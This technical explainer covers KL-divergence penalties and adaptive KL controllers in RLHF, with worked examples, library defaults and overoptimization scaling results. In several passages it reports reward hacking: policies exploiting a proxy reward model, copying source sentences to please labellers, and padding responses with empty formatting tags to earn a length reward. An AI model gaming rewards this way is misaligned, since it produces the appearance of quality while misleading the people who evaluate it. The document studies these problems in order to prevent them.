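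Some code, such as the public RLHF library AlpacaFarm, sets negative per-token log-ratios to zero before using them. Sun and colleagues describe this as accepting bias to reduce variance. The bias can be large. In the two-response example, the clamped average is 0.53 instead of 0.37, and in Schulman's 0.005 example it would be more than eight times the true value. A controller using clamped values would therefore hold the policy much closer to the reference than its target implies.

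Sun and colleagues also compared these formulas as penalties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a fixed β of 0.02, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. A pool of language models compared the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rates, averaged over three runs each, were 46.7 per cent with k1, 47.5 with the clamped version, 47.1 with k2 and 49.0 with k3. The differences are small and hard to interpret, because the same β does not give penalties of the same strength and the comparison did not hold KL equal.

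### Nats per response and nats per token

Because token log-ratios add up, KL per response tends to grow with length. Six nats over 24 tokens is 0.25 nats per token. The same rate over 500 tokens is 125 nats. Read the other way, a per-response target becomes tighter as responses lengthen:

| Response length (tokens) | Nats per token, if the target is 6 per response | Nats per response, if the target is 0.25 per token |
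|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 75 | 0.08 | 19 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 125 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | 500 |

In the 24-token experiments, the 6-nat target allows an average log-ratio of 0.25 per token, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.28 in a token's probability. With a chat model's 500-token answers, the same target would allow an average of only 0.012 per token, a factor of 1.012, so the policy would barely differ from the reference.

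Real training produces some changes that suit a per-response KL target and others that suit a per-token target, so neither unit is right for everything. Suppose the reference opens one response in 400 with a certain greeting, and the policy learns to open every response with it. This adds about 6 nats to each response's KL, whether 20 or 2,000 tokens follow, so a per-response target is the natural choice. A preference for vivid words adds KL at almost every token, so the total rises with length and a per-token target is more natural.

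The choice between per-response and per-token KL hardly mattered in the 2019 style tasks, because every response had the same length. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's code kept sampling to a fixed length of 24 tokens even after the model had produced an end-of-text token. Most later systems let the model end its response earlier, so length can change during training. If responses grow from 250 to 500 tokens while KL per token stays constant, KL per response doubles, and a per-response controller raises β because of length alone. A per-token controller has the opposite weakness. If a 250-token response gains another 250 tokens on which the policy matches the reference exactly, total KL is unchanged but the average halves, so the controller lowers β and the rest of the response can drift further.

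"Per token" is ambiguous. If one response has 10 tokens and a total log-ratio of 5 nats, and another has 490 tokens and a total of 4.9, averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.255 nats per token. Pooling all 500 tokens gives 0.020. Both methods are reasonable and both appear under the same name, so a published per-token target is of little use without the formula.

### When the measurement misleads

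Sampling noise averages out. A mistake in the code does not, and the controller will faithfully adjust β to a wrong number.

The best-documented mistake involves temperature, which controls how random sampling is. A language model gives each token a raw score, or logit. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before converting them to probabilities concentrates sampling on likely tokens. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for the style tasks and built the division into the starting model, so both the reference and the policy included it from the outset. Hugging Face reports that when its reproduction computed log-probabilities without this scaling, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. It describes the test as informal and does not explain the cause.

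A small calculation suggests one. Suppose the reference gives token A a probability of 0.70 before temperature scaling and the policy gives it 0.75, with token B taking the rest. At a temperature of 0.7, the models sample A with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.83, and the true KL is 0.010. If the program samples at 0.7 but scores the tokens with the unscaled probabilities, the average log-ratio is 0.026, more than twice the true value. That would fit Hugging Face's observation if training was making the policy more confident. If the policy becomes less confident, with A falling from 0.70 to 0.65, the faulty average is −0.007, although the true KL is again about 0.010.

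That last figure is negative no matter how many samples one takes. An occasional negative k1 is ordinary noise, but a k1 that stays below zero for many large batches means that the tokens did not come from the distribution being scored. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains that k3 stays non-negative when the tokens come from another source, which would hide the problem, but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. Recording k1 is therefore useful even when the controller uses k3.

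In Hugging Face's problem with Adam, by contrast, the KL really had risen. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, which prevents division by a number near zero. In the first steps, PyTorch's formula makes that constant much smaller than the TensorFlow formula in OpenAI's code does, starting at about 3 per cent of its nominal value with Adam's usual settings. Hugging Face replayed OpenAI's recorded responses and rewards through both versions. After two epochs, the approximate KL from the starting policy was 0.0024 with PyTorch's Adam and 0.00037 with OpenAI's, a factor of six. (The reported figures match k2 averaged over tokens.) The largest increase in any token's probability was a factor of 1.8 with PyTorch's version and 1.2 with OpenAI's. When Hugging Face rewrote Adam to follow the TensorFlow formula, the approximate KL fell to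 0.00037.

These early differences are tiny compared with a target of 6 nats, and the smaller GPT-2 model performed about the same with either version. The larger GPT-2 XL performed differently, and its KL spiked to 17.5 nats with PyTorch's version. An engineer watching the KL curve could mistake either the missing temperature or the aggressive optimiser for a controller that is too weak, but raising the controller's gain would fix neither problem.

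### Clipped log-ratios

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate a batch average, so some implementations clip each response's log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. This is separate from the 2019 controller's clip on the error, which acts after averaging. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out how clipping the log-ratios affects the training objective.

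Clipping helps because it limits how much a single response can contribute. The bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so a smaller τ makes it tighter. However, the clipped penalty no longer equals β times the KL. The difference is at most β times the average amount cut off, and collecting more samples does not reduce it.

Balancing the two terms leads to a rule for τ: clip a fraction 2α of the responses, those with the largest log-ratios in absolute value, where

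α = √[ln(4/δ)/(2n)] + √[ln(4/δ)/(2nK)].

Here n is the number of prompts, K the number of responses per prompt, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 1,024 prompts with one response each and δ = 0.05, the rule clips about 18 per cent of responses. For 100,000 prompts, it clips about 2 per cent. With fewer than about 35 prompts, it sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty from the estimate.

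These fractions look too large for a KL controller. Suppose log-ratios are normal with a mean of 6 nats and the spread used earlier. Clipping the top 18 per cent then lowers the average by about 0.35 nats, three times the 0.11 nats of sampling noise in a batch of 1,024. The rule comes from a worst-case bound, which has to cover distributions much more extreme than a normal one. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when τ is chosen from the same batch it is applied to.

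Clipping affects the controller more when the log-ratios have a heavier tail. If 99 responses have log-ratios of 5 nats and one has 105, the average is 6. Clipped at 10 nats, it is 5.05. A controller with a target of 6 would then lower β by about 1.6 per cent, even though the unclipped average is on target. If clipping is needed to stabilise the penalty, the controller can still use the unclipped average. That average doesn't show how much each response contributes to it, a problem discussed in a later section.

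### The published targets

Ziegler and colleagues used three targets in 2019, all for continuations of 24 tokens:

| Task | Source of the reward | Target (nats per response) | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock sentiment | classifier trained on product reviews | 8 | 0.33 |
| Descriptiveness | human comparisons | 6 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | human comparisons | 10 | 0.42 |

Hugging Face lists a target of 6 for both sentiment and descriptiveness. Its learning curves closely match those it got by running OpenAI's released code, so 6 is probably the setting in that code, and the paper's 10 is the setting for the main sentiment experiments. Those experiments used a 774-million-parameter model, while the released code works only with the 124-million-parameter model. Anyone who uses 6 to reproduce the paper's sentiment result is holding the policy noticeably closer to its reference model than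 the paper did.

The main text of the 2019 paper gives these values but no reason for choosing them. Almost any shared value would have served the paper's purpose, which was to compare runs at equal KL. Choosing a target that gives good output takes more work.

### Finding a target by sweeping it

The direct method is to train the same policy at several KL targets, have someone judge the outputs, and choose a target below the point where judged quality starts to fall. In the 2019 sentiment runs, the proxy reward kept rising with KL even as the text became less natural, so choosing by proxy reward alone would always lead to the largest target tested.

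Targets spaced by a constant factor, such as 3, 6, 12 and 24 nats, cover a wide range with few runs. Each run has to last long enough for KL to settle, which can take hundreds of updates. All runs should also process the same number of responses, because a policy held at 6 nats for twice as long has had more optimisation against the reward model. The 2019 policies could still gain reward at the same KL after 2 million continuations. Checkpoints saved from one unrestrained run as it passes 3, 6 and 12 nats have also processed different numbers of responses, so they provide a first look with little compute but don't replace the sweep.

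Suppose judges compare each policy with the reference on 1,024 prompts and prefer the policy 64, 72, 73 and 61 per cent of the time at the four targets. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 6 and 12 nats are indistinguishable, and quality starts to fall between 12 and 24. Six is the sensible choice because it halves the drift with no measurable loss of quality and leaves room for overshoot. A sweep with one run per target does not measure variation between seeds, which Ziegler and colleagues thought was the largest source of variance in their own human evaluations. They printed no error bars because they could not estimate it.

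Choosing a KL target by human evaluation is reliable only if the judges are independent of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers whose choices trained it, and their summarisation results show why. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, yet the policy had copied 71 per cent of its sentences on Reddit and 98 per cent on news whole from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If the same labellers had judged a sweep of KL targets, they might well have picked the target that produced the most copying.

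Using a separate language model as the judge is cheaper than using human raters. Earlier work found that the pool of judge models used by Sun and colleagues ranked whole systems much as human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This agreement on ordinary systems is encouraging, but it may not extend to policies pushed far enough to exploit a reward model. A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward model may also share its mistakes. Having people read a sample of outputs from the highest KL targets is a reasonable check for both problems.

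### A budget of 0.3 nats per token

A sweep takes a lot of compute, so it is appealing to use a published value instead. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) uses a main KL budget of about 0.3 nats per token.

The study concerns what happens after RLHF, when someone fine-tunes a model for another purpose and it loses some of its safety training. Four Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model were trained to respond safely, then each was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at learning rates from mild to aggressive. As the models drifted from their safety-trained versions, both safety and helpfulness scores fell. At a KL divergence of around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness came close to collapse in all of them. In a further test of 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and training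 method on Mistral, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3.

The budget was then used to design a more robust form of RLHF. The method maximises the lowest average reward among all policies within a given KL of the current policy, rather than the current policy's reward alone. A parameter λ sets how much weight goes to low-reward responses, and its best value is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2 × budget). With a standard deviation of 0.07, a budget of 0.3 gives a λ of 0.09 and a budget of 0.02 gives 0.35. A fifteenfold change in the budget therefore changes λ only about fourfold, and the paper found results fairly insensitive to λ within that range, so a rough budget was good enough. In an adaptive controller, by contrast, the budget would directly set how far the policy moves.

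There are stronger reasons not to copy this number into an RLHF controller. The study measures KL from a model that has already been through RLHF, while an RLHF controller measures it from the model before RLHF. Most of the runs behind the number also used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, where drift is a side effect of learning the examples. RLHF optimises for whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors, so the same number of nats could do more damage. At 0.3, general helpfulness failed because of overfitting, which doesn't show the KL at which a reward model stops being reliable.

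Even within the study, the safety score was falling well before helpfulness collapsed, so 0.3 is not a safe limit for every measure. The safety score fell less in larger models. Someone who cared mainly about safety would have chosen a smaller budget that varied with the model.

The unit of the target also matters. Sabbaghi and colleagues apply k3 to each token and average within each response before averaging across responses. Pooling the tokens instead would hold a different divergence at the same nominal 0.3. A target of 0.3 nats per token amounts to 7.2 nats for a 24-token continuation and 150 nats for a 500-token answer. The first figure is in the middle of the 2019 targets, but probably by coincidence, since those tasks required a change of style in almost every phrase. In a mathematical solution, many tokens are almost forced by the ones before them and contribute little KL, so an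 average of 0.3 may require drastic changes at the few points where the model has a real choice. In a story, where many words are acceptable at each step, the same average could come from a mild shift in tone.

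## How does holding a KL target differ from fixing the coefficient?

An adaptive controller adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target, while a fixed penalty keeps β constant and lets the divergence vary. If training found the optimal policy for an unchanging reward, the two methods would usually give the same result. In practice, they differ because reward scales change, some rewards stop increasing before the policy reaches the KL target, and training stops short of the optimum.

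### β as the price of a nat

A KL budget sets a constrained problem: among all policies whose KL from the reference is at most K nats, find the one with the highest average reward. A common way to solve such problems is to put a price on the limited quantity, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the price until the limit holds. Here that means maximising

E[r(x,y)] − β · (KL(π‖ρ) − K).

The term βK is the same for every policy, so this expression is the penalised reward from the first section plus a constant, and β is the Lagrange multiplier.

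The best policy for a fixed β also earns the most reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than its own. If another policy earned more reward within that limit, its penalty would be no larger, so its penalised reward would be higher, contradicting the first policy's optimality. Conversely, as β falls from a very large value towards zero, the KL of the best policy rises smoothly from zero to some upper limit, so each target below that limit matches exactly one β. In the two-response example, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a target of 0.33 nats gives the same policy as a fixed β of 0.5.

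The coefficient β is measured in units of reward per nat. At the optimum, a slightly larger KL budget raises the best attainable reward by β for each extra nat. If a controller settles at a β of 0.29, allowing one more nat would raise the proxy reward by roughly 0.29 units.

All this assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward stays the same throughout. It also assumes that the constraint binds, meaning a larger budget would allow more reward.

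### When the reward scale changes

Suppose that for every prompt the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Multiplying this bell curve by exp(r/β) and rescaling it gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean moved up to σ²/β. The KL between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The best policy for a given β therefore has

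KL = σ²/(2β²) and average reward = σ²/β = σ√(2·KL).

With σ = 1, a target of 6 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.29. Now suppose that every score doubles, so that σ = 2:

| Situation | β | KL (nats) | Average reward in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.29 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Doubled scale, fixed β | 0.29 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Doubled scale, 6-nat target | 0.58 | 6 | 3.5 |

Under a fixed penalty coefficient β, doubling the reward model's scores quadruples the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, even though the ranking of responses stays the same. An adaptive controller eventually raises β to 0.58, which returns the policy to where it was before the scores doubled.

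The normal model is only a rough guide to real rewards. It reproduces a finding from Bai and colleagues (2022), cited by Korbak and colleagues, that average reward grew roughly in line with the square root of KL throughout RLHF training. However, the formula gives that relation only for fully optimised policies, and Korbak and colleagues regard the pattern during training as unexplained. The model also breaks down at small β. With σ = 1, a β of 0.1 gives 50 nats and an average reward 10 standard deviations above the reference, and a β of 0.03 gives 556 nats and 33 standard deviations. A reward model's scores are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out. Still, the figures suggest that coefficients of this size constrain a policy only weakly, and that run length may limit its drift as much as β does.

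The scale of the reward can easily change by accident. In a reward model trained on pairs, score differences are log odds, so a gap of one unit means a 73 per cent preference and a gap of two means 88 per cent. If a new reward model gives 88 per cent preferences on pairs where the old one gave 73 per cent, perhaps because it trained for longer, its scores on those pairs are twice as far apart.

Ziegler and colleagues faced this problem in their online runs, in which labellers kept rating new responses as the policy improved. After the initial training, they retrained the reward model 19 times during each run, each time starting from the original language model with a new random final layer. They normalised the scores to keep their scale consistent. Most of their summarisation runs combined this retraining with a fixed β, so normalisation partly substituted for a controller.

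Normalisation does not remove the problem completely. The 2019 paper set the variance to 1 over all prompts and responses together, but the KL depends on how much scores differ between responses to the same prompt. If half the variance comes from some prompts having higher scores than others, σ² within a prompt is 0.5, and a β of 0.29 gives 3 nats instead of 6. A retrained reward model could change the share of variance that comes from differences between prompts while keeping the total at 1.

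Many newer systems instead normalise rewards within each prompt using GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. The version in *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, also divides by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every reward leaves the training signal unchanged. A fixed β would then keep the same strength if the KL penalty is placed directly in the loss.

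There is also an argument for letting a larger reward produce more drift. The Bayesian interpretation treats rewards as evidence, so if scores double because better data have justifiably made the reward model more confident, the policy should move further. A fixed β allows this, but a controller cancels the effect of the larger scores, whether they reflect stronger evidence or only a different unit. Holding a KL target is therefore most attractive when the scale of the reward carries no information.

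### One price for every prompt

A controller that targets average KL uses the same β on every prompt, as a fixed penalty does, so neither keeps each prompt's KL at the average. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half. A target of 6 nats then requires a β of about 0.21, and the best policy has a KL of 11.5 nats on each high-variance prompt but only 0.5 on each low-variance one. This allocation gives the highest average reward for that target, because at the optimum an extra nat adds the same reward on every prompt. A 6-nat target therefore shouldn't be read as a limit on any one prompt.

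*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that sets a separate coefficient β for each starting point. The method generates several attempts at a problem and weights attempt n in proportion to exp(βr_n). Because β multiplies the reward r_n, a larger β means a weaker restraint. The method uses bisection to find the β at which the KL between these weights and equal weights meets a budget. When a few attempts score far above the rest, the budget forces a smaller β, which keeps them from dominating the update.

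Bisection can solve for β immediately because the program already has all the rewards and can compute the KL for any β without training. An RLHF controller must wait for training to change the policy. The bisection budget also limits a different quantity, the reweighting behind a single update. The same system has a separate KL penalty, with a fixed coefficient of 0.1 for most applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering.

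### When the reward runs out before the budget

The controller lowers β whenever KL is below the target, so it pushes KL up towards the target as well as down. This is a disadvantage when the policy can earn all the available reward with less drift.

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is correct 5 per cent of the time. A policy that gives only correct responses, in the same proportions as the reference, earns the maximum reward. It makes each correct response 20 times as likely, so its KL from the reference is ln 20, or about 3 nats.

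*Rate or Fate?*, a paper on noisy rewards from automatic checkers, provides a useful way to analyse this case. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL into a part for moving probability between correct and incorrect responses, a part for changes among the correct ones, and a part for changes among the incorrect ones. Only the first part affects this reward. The paper also derives the slope of that part, which equals the change in the log odds of success. A fixed β therefore stops the policy where β times the change in log odds equals 1, the reward for being correct:

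| Fixed β | Share of correct responses | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.99 |
| 0.05 | above 99.99% | 3.00 |

At a β of 0.3, the penalty is too strong and the policy loses 40 per cent of the reward. Below about 0.1, the exact value hardly matters. Doubling the reward at a β of 0.1 would have the same effect as halving β to 0.05, which adds about 0.01 nats of KL divergence. A fixed coefficient is fragile when reward keeps growing as the policy drifts from the reference model, as in the normal model, but robust once the reward saturates.

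If a controller has a target of 6 nats but the policy already gets all the reward at 3, the controller keeps lowering β because KL is only half the target. In constrained optimization, zero is the correct multiplier for a constraint that does not bind, but here it leaves the solution undetermined. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective depends only on expected reward, not on the reference model. Every policy that always succeeds is then equally good. Any positive β, however small, favours the one that keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses.

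With almost no penalty, the policy can drift among correct responses for reasons unrelated to reward, such as sampling noise. If it reaches 6 nats while still always succeeding, the extra 3 nats must come from changes among correct responses. For example, the policy could keep only a twentieth of the correct responses, measured by reference probability. The measured KL would then be on target, even though half of it came from lost variety.

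A target can also be too low. Holding the same policy at 2 nats would limit it to about 82 per cent success. The right target also depends on how difficult the prompt is. Full success takes 0.7 nats if the reference already succeeds half the time, and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. As training data change, a single target can be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

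In the saturating case, it helps to record β alongside KL. A β that keeps falling while reward stays flat suggests that the target is beyond the point where more drift increases reward. It also helps to set a lower limit on β, the remedy for windup in the second section. With a limit of 0.1, the policy above would settle at 2.99 nats. The target would then act as a ceiling on KL, and with β at its limit, the penalty below that ceiling would be an ordinary fixed one. This is closer to what people usually mean by a budget.

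### The same KL after more training

Holding KL at a target does not stop optimisation, even when the target binds and the reward scale stays constant. A policy can keep changing while it remains 6 nats from the reference, because many different policies lie at that divergence and some earn far more reward than others.

In the 2019 test with a known reward function, for example, Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between the trained policies' reward and the best attainable reward at the same KL. They estimated the best attainable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting each by exp(r/β) for a range of β values. Most of the gap closed only after longer training.

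This method of finding the optimum works only at moderate KL. A typical response from a policy at 6 nats is about 400 times as likely under that policy as under the reference, so a few thousand reference samples per prompt may include some such responses. At 20 nats the factor is nearly 500 million. Ziegler and colleagues report that their policies kept gaining reward at KL values too large for them to estimate the optimum in practice, so it is unknown how far those policies fall short of it.

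It follows from the formula for the penalised reward that if a policy π has the same KL from the reference as the optimum π* for some β, its average reward is lower by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). The shortfall in reward therefore measures how far the trained policy is from the best one at that divergence. In the normal model at 6 nats, the best average reward is 3.46 standard deviations. A policy that averages only 2.96 at the same divergence is about 1.7 nats from the optimum. An efficient policy could have reached that reward at 4.4 nats, so the trained policy drifted 1.6 nats further from the reference than necessary.

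If training continues at the same target, the policy can replace changes that don't raise the proxy reward with changes that do. The KL curve stays flat even as the reward model's influence on the responses grows. Experiments are needed to determine whether the true reward also rises. A KL target therefore does not replace a limit on training time.

Retraining the reward model creates a related problem. Suppose a policy has reached its KL target of 6 nats by learning features that the old reward model scored highly and the new one does not. The controller still measures 6 nats and leaves β unchanged, although much of that divergence no longer increases the reward. The policy has to undo old changes before it can make new ones without exceeding the target, and KL alone doesn't show how much of the divergence is still useful.

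### What libraries and recipes chose for learned rewards

The 2019 paper used both methods, without explaining why it gave the style tasks a KL target and summarisation a fixed coefficient.

The controller then became the default in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.11.4, lists adaptive control as switched on, with a starting coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The target and horizon match those in OpenAI's released code for 24-token continuations, and probably came from there. (A separate setting, target_kl, can end PPO's passes over a batch early, and its default of 1.0 has nothing to do with the controller's target.)

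An adaptive default made some sense for this library because no fixed β could suit every reward that users might supply. The trainer accepted any scalar reward, whether from a handwritten rule, a text metric or a preference model, and did not scale or normalise scores by default. A default target is also imperfect, because 6 nats is a much tighter limit on a long answer than on a short one.

Hugging Face dropped the controller when it replaced the trainer. Version 0.9.3 added an experimental second version of the PPO trainer, described in the release notes (*pypi trl 0.9.3*) as "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". A later release removed the old trainer and gave its name to the new one (*Major and breaking changes*). Lambert, in his lecture on regularisation, says that the controller was deleted in this rewrite. The new trainer follows a case study on summarising Reddit posts,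 a task for which even the 2019 paper had used a fixed coefficient. The removal therefore looks more like a result of adopting a different starting point than a judgement against adaptive control.

Hugging Face's current documentation lists a constant KL coefficient of 0.05 and no target or horizon. It also reports a test of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the default KL coefficient. A language model judge gave the trained policy a preferred rate of 64.7 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent for the supervised model. The fixed coefficient was good enough for a working run, but the test did not compare it with an adaptive controller.

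The same page includes debugging advice that works better with a fixed β: the penalised reward should keep going up during training. Under a controller, the penalised reward can fall when nothing is wrong. If KL is 6 nats and β rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the average penalty grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and the penalised reward drops by 0.3, even if the policy has not changed. A fixed β keeps the objective the same throughout training, which makes a run easier to monitor.

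Lambert also gives 0.05 as the static coefficient in open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, where the penalty goes directly into the loss. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced a new training algorithm, used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for every reinforcement learning method it compared on Reddit summarisation with a learned reward model. Sharing a coefficient is simple and looks fair, but different algorithms can reach different KL values with the same β, the problem that led to the 2019 controller.

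The same β can also limit drift more strongly in one run than in another. In the normal model, a β of 0.05 gives a KL of 200 nats if scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and 18 nats if the standard deviation is 0.3. Small constant coefficients are simple to use, but readers can infer little about drift from them unless a recipe also reports the scale of its rewards and the KL at the end of training.

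Some systems used other restraints alongside the KL penalty. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, added next-word training on pretraining text to its objective to repair losses on public language benchmarks. Such a term protects particular abilities directly, whereas a KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference on the training prompts.

### Rewards that a program can check

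Several large training recipes from 2026 have no penalty for drift from a reference model. Most of the evidence for omitting the penalty comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the outcome, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on code.

*GLM-5* gives the most explicit reason for removing the KL term, which is "to accelerate RL improvement". This refers to training on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, where judge models or evaluation systems marked each response as a pass or a fail. The loss still contains a parameter named β, set to 2, but it limits the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. A later stage trained general qualities such as helpfulness and style, partly with learned reward models, which the report calls more susceptible to reward hacking.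 The report describes combining these models with rules and with language models that write evaluations, and using human-written responses as anchors for style.

GLM-5's training recipe dropped the pull towards a reference model during reasoning training, but applied a similar pull towards several earlier checkpoints in the final stage to preserve earlier abilities. That stage trains the policy on log[teacher probability / policy probability] for each token it produces, with the checkpoints as teachers. Averaged over the policy's own output, this quantity is minus the KL divergence from the teacher.

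Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes, from K2 to K3, also have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from an academic project that trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, lists a KL coefficient of 0. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe omitted it.

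Ivison and colleagues reduced collapse in other ways. They sampled 32 responses per prompt in each group, computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, made the test environments more reliable, and dropped tokens from the update when the training and generating versions of the model gave them probabilities that were too different. Lambert argues that long tasks with many tool calls have shifted the main danger from drift away from the starting model to a mismatch with the policy that generated the data. A KL target measured against a frozen reference would not measure that mismatch.

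Drift may still be limited without the penalty. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with β = 0 in which KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses while the verifiable reward climbed. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it trains on the model's own output.

This experience transfers only partly to RLHF. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization, and if a checker is right about every response, its scores remain valid however far the policy moves. That removes the most important reason for limiting drift, though a penalty can still help keep responses varied.

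*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) provides a counterexample. It reports that removing the penalty easily led to training collapse, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that the type of problem may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that when all responses in a group earn the same reward, the reward contributes no gradient, so only the penalty, however small, updates the policy.

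In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, a run without a penalty lost most of its variety within 40 steps, as entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10. A second run used a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then zero. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept improving well after the first run had levelled off. This schedule changes β at set times regardless of the measured KL, so it is neither a fixed penalty nor an adaptive controller. The evidence comes from two runs of one model, but it suggests that a penalty can be useful early and unnecessary later, a pattern that neither a constant β nor a constant KL target would produce.

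Verifiable rewards can also be wrong. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their 14,601 original tasks, it judged 76.4 per cent of the checking programs too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that another 10.9 per cent of tasks leaked the answer. In the visual-spatial study, a policy left out the observations it was supposed to write before answering. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by repeating empty formatting tags.

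Ivison and colleagues repaired the weak checks instead of restraining the policy. After they repaired checks automatically and removed tasks with other faults, the trained model's score on one terminal benchmark rose from 59.8 to 65.6 per cent. On a harder benchmark it rose from 27.3 to 29.6 per cent, a difference close to the measurement error. Such repairs are possible because someone can read a checking program, find the missing test and add it. A learned reward model has no comparable list of rules to correct, so limiting how far the policy can move remains more important there.

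## Does a KL target limit reward-model overoptimization better than a fixed penalty?

A literature search found no experiment that trains the same policy with an adaptive controller and with a constant β, then compares the true reward. One may exist, but the overoptimization studies described below do not include it. The answer therefore has to come from indirect evidence about how true reward changes with KL, β and training time.

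A direct test would compare runs at several fixed coefficients with controller runs whose targets match the fixed runs' final KL values. It would also need runs with no penalty, stopped at the same KL values, because stopping early takes less compute and also limits drift. A judge independent of the reward model would score every policy, and some runs would continue long after KL had levelled off. Researchers have run parts of this test separately.

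### Gold reward as a function of KL

Measuring overoptimization precisely with human labellers is expensive because it takes many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large "gold" reward model. This 6-billion-parameter model, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

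PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy on a proxy's scores. The gold model scored the policy's responses too, but its scores played no part in the training. In most runs the KL coefficient was zero. Gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fitted well:

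gold reward = d · (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and a little algebra shows that it has the same shape around the peak whatever a and b are:

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Gold reward, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
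| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

On this curve, a KL target that is half or double the optimum still keeps at least 92 per cent of the possible gain. A target four times the optimum loses 39 per cent of the gain, while a target a quarter of the optimum loses 15 per cent, so it is safer to guess low. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably does not hold at very small KL.

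The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b move the peak a long way. If a/b is 3, the peak is at 55 nats, and lowering b by 10 per cent moves it to 106. Policy size mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against proxies of the same size, peaked at almost the same KL.

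Retraining the reward model during a run should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for k rounds of retraining, assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances d add up across rounds. It adds b·d·log k to the gold reward, which makes the best d k times larger and the best KL k² times larger, so four rounds would raise the best KL sixteenfold. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but it suggests that a target chosen for a single reward model could be far too low for a run that keeps retraining it.

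### Raising the penalty compared with stopping early

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. With larger coefficients, KL levelled off instead of continuing to climb, and gold reward levelled off earlier. They describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

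The penalty did raise the proxy reward at any given KL. Suppose a run without a penalty passes 20 nats after 300 updates, and a run with one settles at 20 nats after 1,000. According to this result, the two policies have about the same gold reward at 20 nats, but the penalised one has a higher proxy reward. Someone who watched only the proxy would wrongly conclude that the penalised policy was better.

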